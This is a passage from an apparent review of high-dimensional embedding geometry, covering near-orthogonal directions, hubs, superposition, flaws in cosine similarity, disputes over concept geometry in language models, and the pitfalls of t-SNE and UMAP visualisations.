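On a map, two towns close to a third can't be far from each other. Suppose that in 1,000 dimensions B and C each lie at 80° from A. The cosine of 80° is 0.174, which is 5.5 standard deviations above chance, so both are clearly related to A. The cosine between B and C is

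$$\cos(B,C) = \cos 80^\circ \cos 80^\circ + \sin 80^\circ \sin 80^\circ \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the parts of B and C that are perpendicular to A. If those parts are unrelated, $\cos\varphi$ is near 0 and the result is about 0.03, an angle of 88°. That is less than one standard deviation from chance, so nobody could tell B and C from a random pair.

In Karlgren and Kanerva's example, "glass" is related to both "gin" and "silicate", although gin and silicate are unrelated. Similarly, in Tversky's example, Cuba is similar to both Jamaica and Russia, although Jamaica and Russia are not similar to each other. In 1,000 dimensions, this pattern can be represented by angles of 80°, 80° and 88°, which easily satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the pattern looks like a violation of it on a plane.

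However, their numerical example uses 70°, and they write that two such angles reveal next to nothing about the third. This isn't right in 1,000 dimensions, where the expected cosine between B and C is $0.342^2 = 0.117$, an angle of 83°. That cosine is 3.7 standard deviations above the average for random vectors. The relation is detectable for a pair chosen in advance, but it would be easy to miss in a search, because about ten of every 100,000 random vectors would be at least as close to B. The claim is closer to true in 128 dimensions, where the same cosine is only 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

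### Distances bunch together

The squared distance between two random points is a sum of $d$ terms, one per coordinate. If each coordinate is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the sum averages $2d$, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{2d}$, with a standard deviation of about 1 however large $d$ is. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none was below 20.

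*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) shows that, for points like these, the gap between the largest and smallest distance settles at a constant as dimensions are added. The constant depends on the number of points. The gap shrinks only relative to the average distance, which keeps growing, whereas Nielsen and colleagues describe this "concentration of distances" as the gap itself shrinking to zero. Among 10,000 random points in a unit square, the nearest neighbour is typically about a hundred times closer than an average point. For the same number of points in a 50-dimensional cube, *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives a median distance of 1.97 to the nearest neighbour and an average distance of 2.87 between points. The nearest neighbour is then more than two thirds as far away as a random point, and a little noise can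 make another point the nearest.

Distances in high dimensions can still be useful, because concepts aren't random points. Suppose two clusters in 1,000 dimensions have centres 20 apart, and each has the normal variation just described in every coordinate. Two points in the same cluster are then about 44.7 apart, and two points in different clusters about 49.0. The difference is only about a tenth, but distances of each kind vary by only about 1, so a point's nearest neighbour will almost always come from its own cluster, although which member of the cluster it is will be close to random.

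*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers still do reasonably well in high dimensions, although the concentration of distances should make them no better than guessing. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that neighbours can reflect the true structure of the data even when noise dominates the distances. Two spaces can therefore have the same groups but differ, for no interesting reason, in which single neighbour is nearest to each item.

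### Hubs and empty averages

Some items turn up as near neighbours of a great many others. Tversky and Hutchinson found this with "fruit" and took it as a sign of conceptual structure, but in high dimensions it also happens without any. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain why. If $x$ and $y$ are random points, the vectors to them from the centre are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

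$$|x-y|^2 \approx |x|^2 + |y|^2.$$

A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest has a smaller $|x|^2$, which makes it closer to all the other points. Such points are called hubs. Removing them doesn't help, because the next most central points become hubs.

High dimension produces hubs only when the density of points varies. Points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have no hubs, since no point is more central than another. Real data vary a lot in density. When the image network DINOv2 represents pictures from the ImageNet collection, the top 1% of pictures appear over four times as often as average in other pictures' lists of five nearest neighbours, and 10% appear in no list at all. With the newer DINOv3, these figures rise to eight times and 20%. Scaling all vectors to the same length, as cosine similarity does in effect, only partly removes hubs. Salvy and colleagues removed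 them almost entirely from the 17 combinations of data and network they tested, using an older method that repeatedly rescales each distance according to how far away the two points' own neighbours are.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models. When they compared vocabulary vectors by ordinary distance, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces or, in one model, the string "madeupword0000". To predict a word, a model instead compares the vector for the text so far with every vocabulary vector and turns the results into probabilities. The hubs in this comparison are words like "the" and "and", which are likely in many places. When the model Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time on one set of texts, compared with 28% for other predictions. A researcher's list of neighbours can be full of junk that has no effect on what the model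 does, because the model never compares vocabulary vectors with each other.

In many dimensions, an average can bear little resemblance to any of its members, unlike the middle of a group of towns on a map, which is near the towns. If 100 unrelated words have vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other, their average has length 0.1 and lies at 84° from every one of them. Yet it is still every word's nearest neighbour, just as "fruit" was when each fruit had its own axis. An average is therefore a hub by construction, and being the nearest neighbour of all its members is no evidence that they have anything in common.

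Karlgren and Kanerva think it is reasonable to average "coffee", "tea" and "cocoa" to represent hot drinks. They object to averaging words for drinking, cups and cinnamon buns to represent *fika*, the Swedish coffee break, because the result doesn't correspond to any definite notion. The length of the average helps tell these cases apart. If the 100 words had cosines of 0.3 with one another, their average would have length 0.55 and lie at 56° from each. Gärdenfors's prototypes, which are averages of examples, represent something only if the examples share a component in this way.

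### Intrinsic dimension

A box of string is a three-dimensional container, but one number, the distance along the string, is enough to say where on a given piece a point lies. Karlgren and Kanerva use this comparison to explain intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the data vary. One way to estimate it is to count neighbours. If $N(r)$ points lie within distance $r$ of an item, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 2 on a line, 4 on a surface and $2^D$ in a $D$-dimensional region, so

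$$D \approx \log_2 \frac{N(2r)}{N(r)}.$$

An earlier experiment by Karlgren and two colleagues examined the neighbourhoods of 100,000 points in a word space and found far fewer dimensions locally than in the space as a whole. Concentration and hubs depend mostly on the local number of dimensions, which is one reason both effects are weaker in real embeddings than in random points with as many coordinates.

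The intrinsic dimension of a set of data is the number of ways the data can vary, which may be smaller than the number of perpendicular directions in the flat subspace containing it. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, for example, but one number is enough to give a position on it. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found that information about hierarchies, such as Osaka being part of Japan, occupies a flat subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with 3,000 to 5,000. The intrinsic dimension of the data in that subspace may be lower.

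Vectors confined to a smaller subspace are also more likely to have a large cosine by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations above zero. If the vectors vary in only 200 of these dimensions, the same cosine is only 1.4 standard deviations above zero and could easily be due to chance.

### More directions than axes

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are exactly perpendicular, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly so. The chance that two random directions have a cosine beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ directions there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so a set in which no pair exceeds the limit must exist as long as $N$ is below

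$$e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which allows angles between about 84° and 96°, this gives 28,000 directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 and 22 trillion in the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. Tripling the number of dimensions cubes the number of directions. These figures are lower limits, and Guha finds that trained models pack their vectors much more efficiently than the standard formula of this kind predicts.

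Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn to use this. They trained a tiny network to compress five features, or properties of its input, into two numbers and then recover the features. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

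Superposition makes features interfere with each other. If five features share two dimensions and their directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, each of its neighbours therefore reads as 0.31 and the other two features read as −0.81. A unit that sets negative totals to zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31 as well. The errors add up when many features are present at once. If 100 features are active in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by 0.16. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present, and most concepts are absent from most sentences.

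If a model stores concepts this way, a single axis need not mean anything, since each one carries small contributions from thousands of features. In some layers, each unit passes its own total through a simple function. This gives the axes a special role, and features sometimes line up with units there. In a word embedding, nothing favours the axes. Elhage and colleagues say it's unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. Still, it would be unwise to look for shared dimensions by matching single units, so researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for other directions.

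### What cosine similarity leaves open

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarity can be arbitrary, even though rotation does not affect it. They study a simple model of the kind used to recommend films. Let $X$ be a table of which users chose which items. The model is fitted by finding two smaller tables, $A$ and $B$, such that $XAB^\top$ is close to $X$. Each row of $XA$ is then a user's vector, each row of $B$ is an item's vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether that user will choose that item.

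Training minimises the error plus a penalty on large numbers. One common version is

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\|AB^\top\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the product $AB^\top$ appears in it. Now take any table $D$ that stretches or shrinks each axis separately. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$ leaves the product as it was, because $ADD^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$. The predictions and the penalty don't change, but the angles between items do.

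Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Shrinking the second axis to a tenth turns them into (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Stretching it tenfold gives a cosine of −0.98. The scores stay the same because the user vectors are rescaled in the opposite direction. For example, a user at (3, 2) gives the first item a score of 5, and after the shrinking the same user is at (3, 20) and still gives it 5. When the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of the rescaling $D$ makes all the items perpendicular to each other, so by cosine similarity each item is similar only to itself.

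The argument does not apply if the penalty covers the two sets of vectors separately, as $\lambda(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2)$. Stretching one set then raises the penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives good similarities. They prove their result only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Ordinary training usually settles the scale of each axis in a deep network, but that scale is not guaranteed to suit human judgments of similarity. Switching to ordinary distance does not solve the problem, because stretching an axis changes distances as well. Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine similarity from the start, or computing it after mapping the vectors back into the space of the original data.

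*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared human judgments of similarity with cosines from BERT, a language model from Google. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after allowing for words with several meanings. So when the words nearest each other in a model differ from those people judge most similar, the difference may come from using cosine as the measure.

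### Are perpendicular concepts a discovery?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked what properties a vector for "animal" must have if adding it to a model's vector for the text so far makes animal words more probable without favouring one animal over another. Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the logarithm of the odds of "dog" against "robin" by $\ell \cdot (\text{dog} - \text{robin})$. Those odds stay the same only if $\ell$ is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for the two words, and the same condition applies to every other pair of animals. From such requirements, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the vector from "animal" to "mammal" and to the vector from "mammal" to "bird". They represent a set of categories such as mammals, birds, reptiles and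 fish as a polytope, a solid with one corner for each category.

They tested this prediction on Google's Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. The test used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that files English words under more general ones. They "whitened" the word vectors, shifting their average to zero and rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. The cosine between a category's vector and the difference between that vector and its subcategory's vector was then close to 0, as predicted. Results for Llama 3 were largely similar.

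In 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that one would expect the same results even without meaningful structure. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, and on a model with random, untrained word vectors. Both tests produced perpendicular directions and polytopes. They got the same results for joy and sadness, which they thought should point in opposite directions. This last example is weaker evidence than the others, because words for opposite feelings occur in much the same sentences.

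Their explanation is that word vectors in high dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and whitening pushes them closer to it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example with six perpendicular word vectors, $a$ to $f$, and an invented category, "blegg", for the first three. On the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for "blegg" is the average $(a+b+c)/3$. Its dot products with $a$ and with itself are both 1/3, so the step from "blegg" to its member $a$ is exactly perpendicular to "blegg", even though the category is meaningless. The polytopes are equally unsurprising, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so four categories will nearly always form one.

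The pattern is therefore not evidence on its own, but this doesn't rule out everything Park and colleagues found. In the published version of their study, they shuffled the word vectors, giving each word the vector of another word. The shuffled categories were also perpendicular, as expected from the "blegg" example. Park and colleagues then estimated every category from a separate random 70% of its words. The values for the real vectors stayed near 0, but those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2, a shift they considered far too large to be due to chance.

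Sampling alone can produce that figure. If all words are perpendicular and a subcategory has half the words of its parent category, separate 70% samples give a cosine of −0.24, because the parent's vector has no relation to the words missing from its sample. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near 0, which could happen only if the vector for "animal" fitted animal words not used to estimate it. Another test confirms this. Words held out of the estimate had roughly the predicted component along their category's vector, while random words had almost none, and shuffling destroyed this difference, which high dimension can't produce. A reader who tried random sets of words, in a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, also got polytopes, but their corners were nearer the centre than those for animals. That fits the earlier point about averages, since the average of unrelated words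 is a short vector.

Gemma's word vectors share many groups with WordNet, which people compiled, but this doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Ordinary statistics of text are enough to produce the same nearly perpendicular steps from category to subcategory. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built vectors by assuming only that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, with the excess falling off exponentially with distance in WordNet. These vectors showed the steps, but not when Nava and Wyart assigned the parent categories at random.

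### Local neighbourhoods and global layout

Most pairs of words have nothing to do with each other, but a vector space still gives an exact number for how close they are. Karlgren and Kanerva ask how "dodecahedron" is related to "chilly", which it isn't, and whether a cow is more like a donkey than a skillet is like a kettle, which may be a meaningless comparison. They conclude that the global layout of a semantic space is unlikely to mean much. For example, they expect "boat" and "ship" to be as close in an English space as *Boot* and *Schiff* are in a German one, but see no reason for the words for boats to have the same position relative to the words for trees in both spaces.

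A relation too weak to detect in any one pair of words can be obvious in the average of many pairs. With 100 animal words and 100 plant words in 1,000 dimensions, the average of the 10,000 cosines between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003 if the directions were random, so a consistent shift of 0.01 would be easy to detect. Nava and Wyart found large-scale structure of this kind in both simple word vectors and Gemma's. Among words for organisms, the directions of greatest variation separate animals from plants, and the next directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

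Karlgren and Kanerva's positive claim, that a neighbourhood can be meaningful even where the layout of the whole space isn't, is better supported. The position of "turquoise" depends on its relations to other hues and to the phrases people use them in, not on its distance from dinosaur species or modal verbs. Among the colours, cosines can be well above chance, and a few dimensions may describe most of the variation. A difference between two distances is therefore much more likely to be meaningful there, provided the neighbours aren't hubs.

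## Tests of two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional data

Researchers who want to see the neighbourhoods in a high-dimensional space usually draw a projection, a flat picture with one dot per item. Multidimensional scaling can produce one, but it fits all the distances at once as well as possible, and in many dimensions most of them are large and nearly equal. Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep each item's close neighbours close. Their pictures often show separate clusters, but the way the methods work only partly supports interpreting the clusters as groups of concepts and the gaps between them as differences in meaning.

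### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. It begins by turning distances in the original space into probabilities. The probability that item $i$ would pick item $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-|x_i-x_j|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-|x_i-x_k|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

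Suppose the only items near "dog" are "wolf" at distance 1, "cat" at 2 and "horse" at 3. With $\sigma = 1$, the probabilities are 0.81 for "wolf", 0.18 for "cat" and 0.015 for "horse".

Each item has its own width $\sigma_i$, which controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each item should have. The program then adjusts each width until the item's probabilities are spread over about that many others, so items in crowded regions get smaller widths than isolated ones. Averaging the two probabilities for each pair and dividing by the number of items, $n$, gives $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, which sums to 1 over all $i$ and $j$.

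Next, every item gets a position $y_i$ on the page, and each pair gets a second probability that depends on how far apart its dots are:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+|y_i-y_j|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+|y_k-y_l|^2)^{-1}}.$$

This function has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. A bell curve of width 1 drops to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 3, while this function does so at about 10. The tail is there because an item in many dimensions can have far more equally distant neighbours than fit around a dot on a page. Some of them have to move outwards, and the heavy tail lets them do so with little penalty.

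Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

A pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.001$ adds 0.023 to this sum, but a pair with $p$ near 0 adds almost nothing wherever its dots are. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) explains that each step combines an attraction between neighbours with a repulsion between all pairs. Most programs multiply the attraction by a constant during the first steps, which is called early exaggeration. They stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, which may not be the best one.

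McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each link. These strengths don't have to sum to 1. UMAP compares each pair's strength in the data, $v$, with its strength in the picture, $w$. According to *ActUp* (2023), it adds up the following mismatch over all pairs:

$$v\log\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-w}.$$

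The second term directly penalises drawing unlinked items close together. To save time, UMAP calculates the resulting repulsion for only a few randomly chosen items at each step. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) finds that the attractive forces have the same form in both methods and attributes the differences between their pictures mainly to the repulsion.

### What size, gaps and position leave open

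The size of an island in a t-SNE plot doesn't reliably show how varied its members are. If every distance inside an isolated cluster doubles, t-SNE also doubles the widths it uses to convert distances into probabilities, so the probabilities and the island stay the same. A tight cluster of near-synonyms and a loose cluster of vaguely related words can therefore look equally large.

The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. At a distance of five widths, the weight in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ is about 0.000004, and at ten widths it is about $2\times10^{-22}$. Both are effectively zero compared with the weights of close neighbours, so doubling the distance between two well-separated clusters hardly changes the picture. The repulsion and the starting positions largely determine the size of the gap. A picture that places "birds" closer to "tools" than to "fish" is therefore very weak evidence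 about the original distances.

Positions on the page mean even less, because the formula for $q_{ij}$ contains only distances between dots. Rotating, mirroring or shifting the whole picture doesn't change any $q_{ij}$, so the horizontal and vertical axes don't stand for anything. If animals appear in the top left of both a picture made from people's judgments and one made from a model's vectors, that is no evidence that the people and the model organise concepts in the same way.

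### Proofs about clusters and outliers

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase can find well-separated clusters in the data. People looking at a t-SNE picture have to reason in the other direction, from groups in the picture to clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that they can't infer from the picture how strong those clusters are.

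They measure strength with the silhouette score. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the score $S$ of the whole data set is the average over all items. It is near 1 when the clusters are far apart compared with their width and near 0 when they are barely separated. The theorem is that for any data set $X$ divided into clusters of at least two items, and any $\varepsilon$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a data set $X_\varepsilon$ of the same size such that

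$$S(X_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,S(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{t-SNE}_\rho(X_\varepsilon) = \text{t-SNE}_\rho(X)$$

for every perplexity $\rho$. Here $\text{t-SNE}_\rho(X)$ is the set of all arrangements at which the forces on the dots balance. So a picture of data with a silhouette score of 0.8 could equally be a picture of data with a score of 0.008.

The proof depends on what happens when the same constant $C$ is added to every squared distance. Each exponential in $p_{j|i}$ is multiplied by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the factor cancels. For "dog" and its three neighbours, adding 100 has this effect:

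| | wolf | cat | horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance from dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| Distance after adding 100 to the square | 10.05 | 10.20 | 10.44 |
| Probability | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.015 |

Adding the constant makes "horse" only 4% further away than "wolf" instead of three times as far, but the probabilities t-SNE uses stay exactly the same. A large enough constant makes all the distances almost equal, which brings the silhouette score down towards zero. A set of $n$ points with the new distances always exists in $n-1$ dimensions. Bergam and colleagues constructed such a set from real data on 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers for each cell, and the t-SNE pictures of the original and constructed data were almost indistinguishable.

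The impostor keeps the rank order of all the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The theorem therefore concerns the sizes of the distances, and a cluster can be real despite a low silhouette score. The two clusters in 1,000 dimensions described earlier have a score of only 0.09, although nearly every point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own cluster. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE in effect ignores that amount, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge can be useful.

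Another of their results is a more serious criticism of t-SNE. They took 200 points that were all at distance 1 from one another, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and got completely different pictures depending on the changes. Any picture that t-SNE can make from any data can also come from almost equidistant points. They designed the changes to produce particular pictures, which random errors wouldn't do. However, unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly equidistant, so a t-SNE picture of them can depend on very small differences.

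Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE picture. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the separation disappeared. Like other averages in high dimensions, the new point was a hub, and it pulled most of the others towards itself. They also ran a milder test on vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points that linked different topics halved the silhouette score of the articles in the picture.

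Outliers have almost the opposite problem: t-SNE hides them. Bergam and colleagues define a data set's outlier number $\alpha$ as the width of the empty gap between one point and all the rest, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than 1). For any t-SNE picture $Y$ of $n$ items, whatever the data,

$$\alpha(Y) \le 3.266 + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. The reason is that the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ of an isolated item must sum to 1 like anyone else's, so something always attracts it. In practice the number rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of financial data with 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with everyone else. Principal component analysis (PCA), which simply projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart.

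Some of these problems would remain whatever method was used. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask when it is possible to draw linked items less than some distance $r$ apart and unlinked items at least $r$ apart. If "fruit" has links to 20 fruits that have no links to each other, a flat picture has room for only five of them. They prove that, for nearly all possible patterns of links among $n$ items, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to $\log n$, even in spaces much more flexible than Euclidean space. They also cite an older theorem that nearly all patterns need at least $n/15$ dimensions in Euclidean space, or 667 for 10,000 items. But most possible patterns link about half of all pairs, unlike real lists of neighbours. If every item has the same small number of links, the number of dimensions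 needed grows much more slowly, though it still exceeds two once there are enough items.

### The dispute over single-cell biology

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Each cell is then represented by a long vector, like a word in a language model, and t-SNE and UMAP pictures of these vectors have become standard. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared such pictures with the original data and concluded that the pictures do more harm than good, even for exploration.

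Chari and Pachter listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data and in the two-dimensional picture. The Jaccard distance between two lists is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It averaged more than 0.7, which means that on average fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the correlation between the rankings in the picture and in the data was at most 0.4. In groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times higher in the picture than in the data.

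Some of these distortions would have led to wrong conclusions. Two methods of merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the gene data, but the UMAP pictures showed good mixing for one method and almost none for the other. To show how arbitrary the pictures were, Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso, which arranges cells in any shape the user likes. An elephant-shaped arrangement preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

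Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures assess distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They tested how well the same kinds of picture represent neighbours and classes. In the t-SNE and UMAP pictures, over 90% of a cell's neighbours were of its own type, compared with under 62% for the elephant and for flat PCA pictures. The t-SNE and UMAP pictures also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the others kept less than 5%. Their cell types formed much more distinct clusters, with silhouette scores at least 0.3 higher.

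This refutes the elephant argument, but saying that "neighbourhoods survive" overstates the result. Every method kept fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, so usually at least six of the ten dots nearest to a cell were not among its true nearest neighbours, even if they were of the right type. The pictures preserve groups well, individual neighbours badly and distances even worse.

The test of groups is also partly circular, because the cell types came from clustering the same data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same graph of neighbours to the clustering program and to the program that draws the picture, so the two can agree even if the graph is misleading. Lause and colleagues anticipated this problem and simulated cells from known classes, which t-SNE and UMAP again separated when the other methods failed. This is good evidence that the pictures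 show classes that exist, but it doesn't test whether they also show separate groups in data that vary continuously. Chari and Pachter found an example of this when UMAP, at some settings, split a rolled-up sheet of points into separate pieces.

Lause and colleagues found higher silhouette scores in the pictures than in the gene data. They suggest that the high dimension makes distances in the gene data less meaningful, so preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam's group would call the same increase an exaggeration. Both can be right, because noise may hide real cell types in the original distances, and t-SNE may still make those types look more distinct than they are.

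Both sides of the single-cell dispute reject taking measurements from the picture, but they still disagree about whether it is a good place to look for ideas. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) defend that use in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review whose 21 authors include Kobak and McInnes. Their own pictures have revealed unexpected patterns, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, which an analyst could then check by reading the papers. They also note that clustering is criticised less than these pictures, though it forces every item into a discrete group and may distort the data more.

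### Why misuse persists

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that years of warnings about these methods had little effect. The researchers reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive pictures to explore data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues considered the two methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging the distances between points, the distances between clusters, how separate labelled classes are, or how dense a cluster is. Misuse was common in all four of these tasks. The pattern was similar when they excluded papers from before two popular guides appeared, in 2016 and 2019.

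Jeon and colleagues were counting methods that don't suit the task, and didn't check how many of the papers reached false conclusions. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also misuses by their standard. They approve of t-SNE for finding outliers partly because people in a user study identified outliers better with it than with PCA. That approval conflicts with the fraud example and fits poorly with the limit that Bergam and colleagues proved, so anyone looking for extreme items should check the original distances.

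In interviews with 12 researchers who use such pictures, eight said they had adjusted the settings by hand to make the picture attractive or easy to interpret. Four of them didn't know what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Jeon and colleagues then interviewed eight specialists. Five blamed the fact that t-SNE and UMAP have well-maintained software, which is much easier to find and run than the alternatives, and two suspected that people simply prefer pictures with clear clusters. If so, choosing settings by eye favours clear clusters, and t-SNE tends to exaggerate how clear clusters are.

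### Checks before trusting a picture

The mutual nearest-neighbour score gives a direct measure of how well the picture preserves neighbourhoods. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space and $M_k(i)$ is the set in the picture, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}.$$

A random arrangement would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or 0.5% for ten neighbours among 2,000 items. A score of 15% would be thirty times that, but would still mean that eight or nine of the ten neighbours are wrong. Scores for individual items are also useful, because a picture can be accurate in one region and misleading in another. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, describe a method for detecting unreliable pictures and choosing settings, and the software in *Interactive visualization of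 metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows where a picture distorts distances.

An analyst should also draw the picture several times, from different starting positions and with different perplexities or numbers of neighbours. When Chari and Pachter compared mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, some groups of cells seemed unique to one condition at one setting but not at another. A feature that disappears like this isn't worth explaining, and even one that persists may be misleading, because an impostor data set with very weak clusters gives the same t-SNE pictures as the original at every perplexity.

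An analyst can check whether the method draws islands even when the data have no groups by running the same program, with the same settings, on random points. The analyst generates as many points as there are items, from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and the same variation in each direction as the real data. If islands appear, similar islands in the real picture are not evidence of groups. Low perplexities are especially risky because, when each point attracts only one or two others, even random points tend to form small clumps.

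In theory, t-SNE's best picture of exactly equidistant points is a single dot. All pairs have the same $p$, so a perfect match needs all distances on the page to be equal. With more than three items, that is possible only if every dot is in the same place. Li and Mossel prove a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere when all the widths are equal. In the best picture, nearly all the points are inside a tiny disc, and most dots in the disc have a close neighbour that is far away in the original space. Plotting software normally enlarges the picture to fill the page, so readers need the scale on the axes to see how small the disc is.

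The cloud test doesn't detect when the method has split a continuous sheet into separate groups, so any group that still looks real needs a test on the original vectors. An analyst can compare distances between those vectors within and across groups, and check whether a classifier trained on some of the items can assign the others to the right group. To compare a person's concept space with a model's, it is better to use the two original tables of distances than the pictures.

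## Behavioural experiments that give people and models the same task

A network can fail to match people's judgments simply because researchers gave it a different task. Many researchers therefore now show models the same items as people, collect the same kind of judgment from both, and fit a space to each set of answers.

### The odd-one-out task

Most of these experiments use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with photographs. In each trial a person sees three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and picks the one least like the other two. Martin Hebart and colleagues have collected 4.7 million usable choices from 12,340 people online. These choices cover only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. But each triplet contains three pairs, so each pair of objects appears about eight times on average, usually with a different third object.

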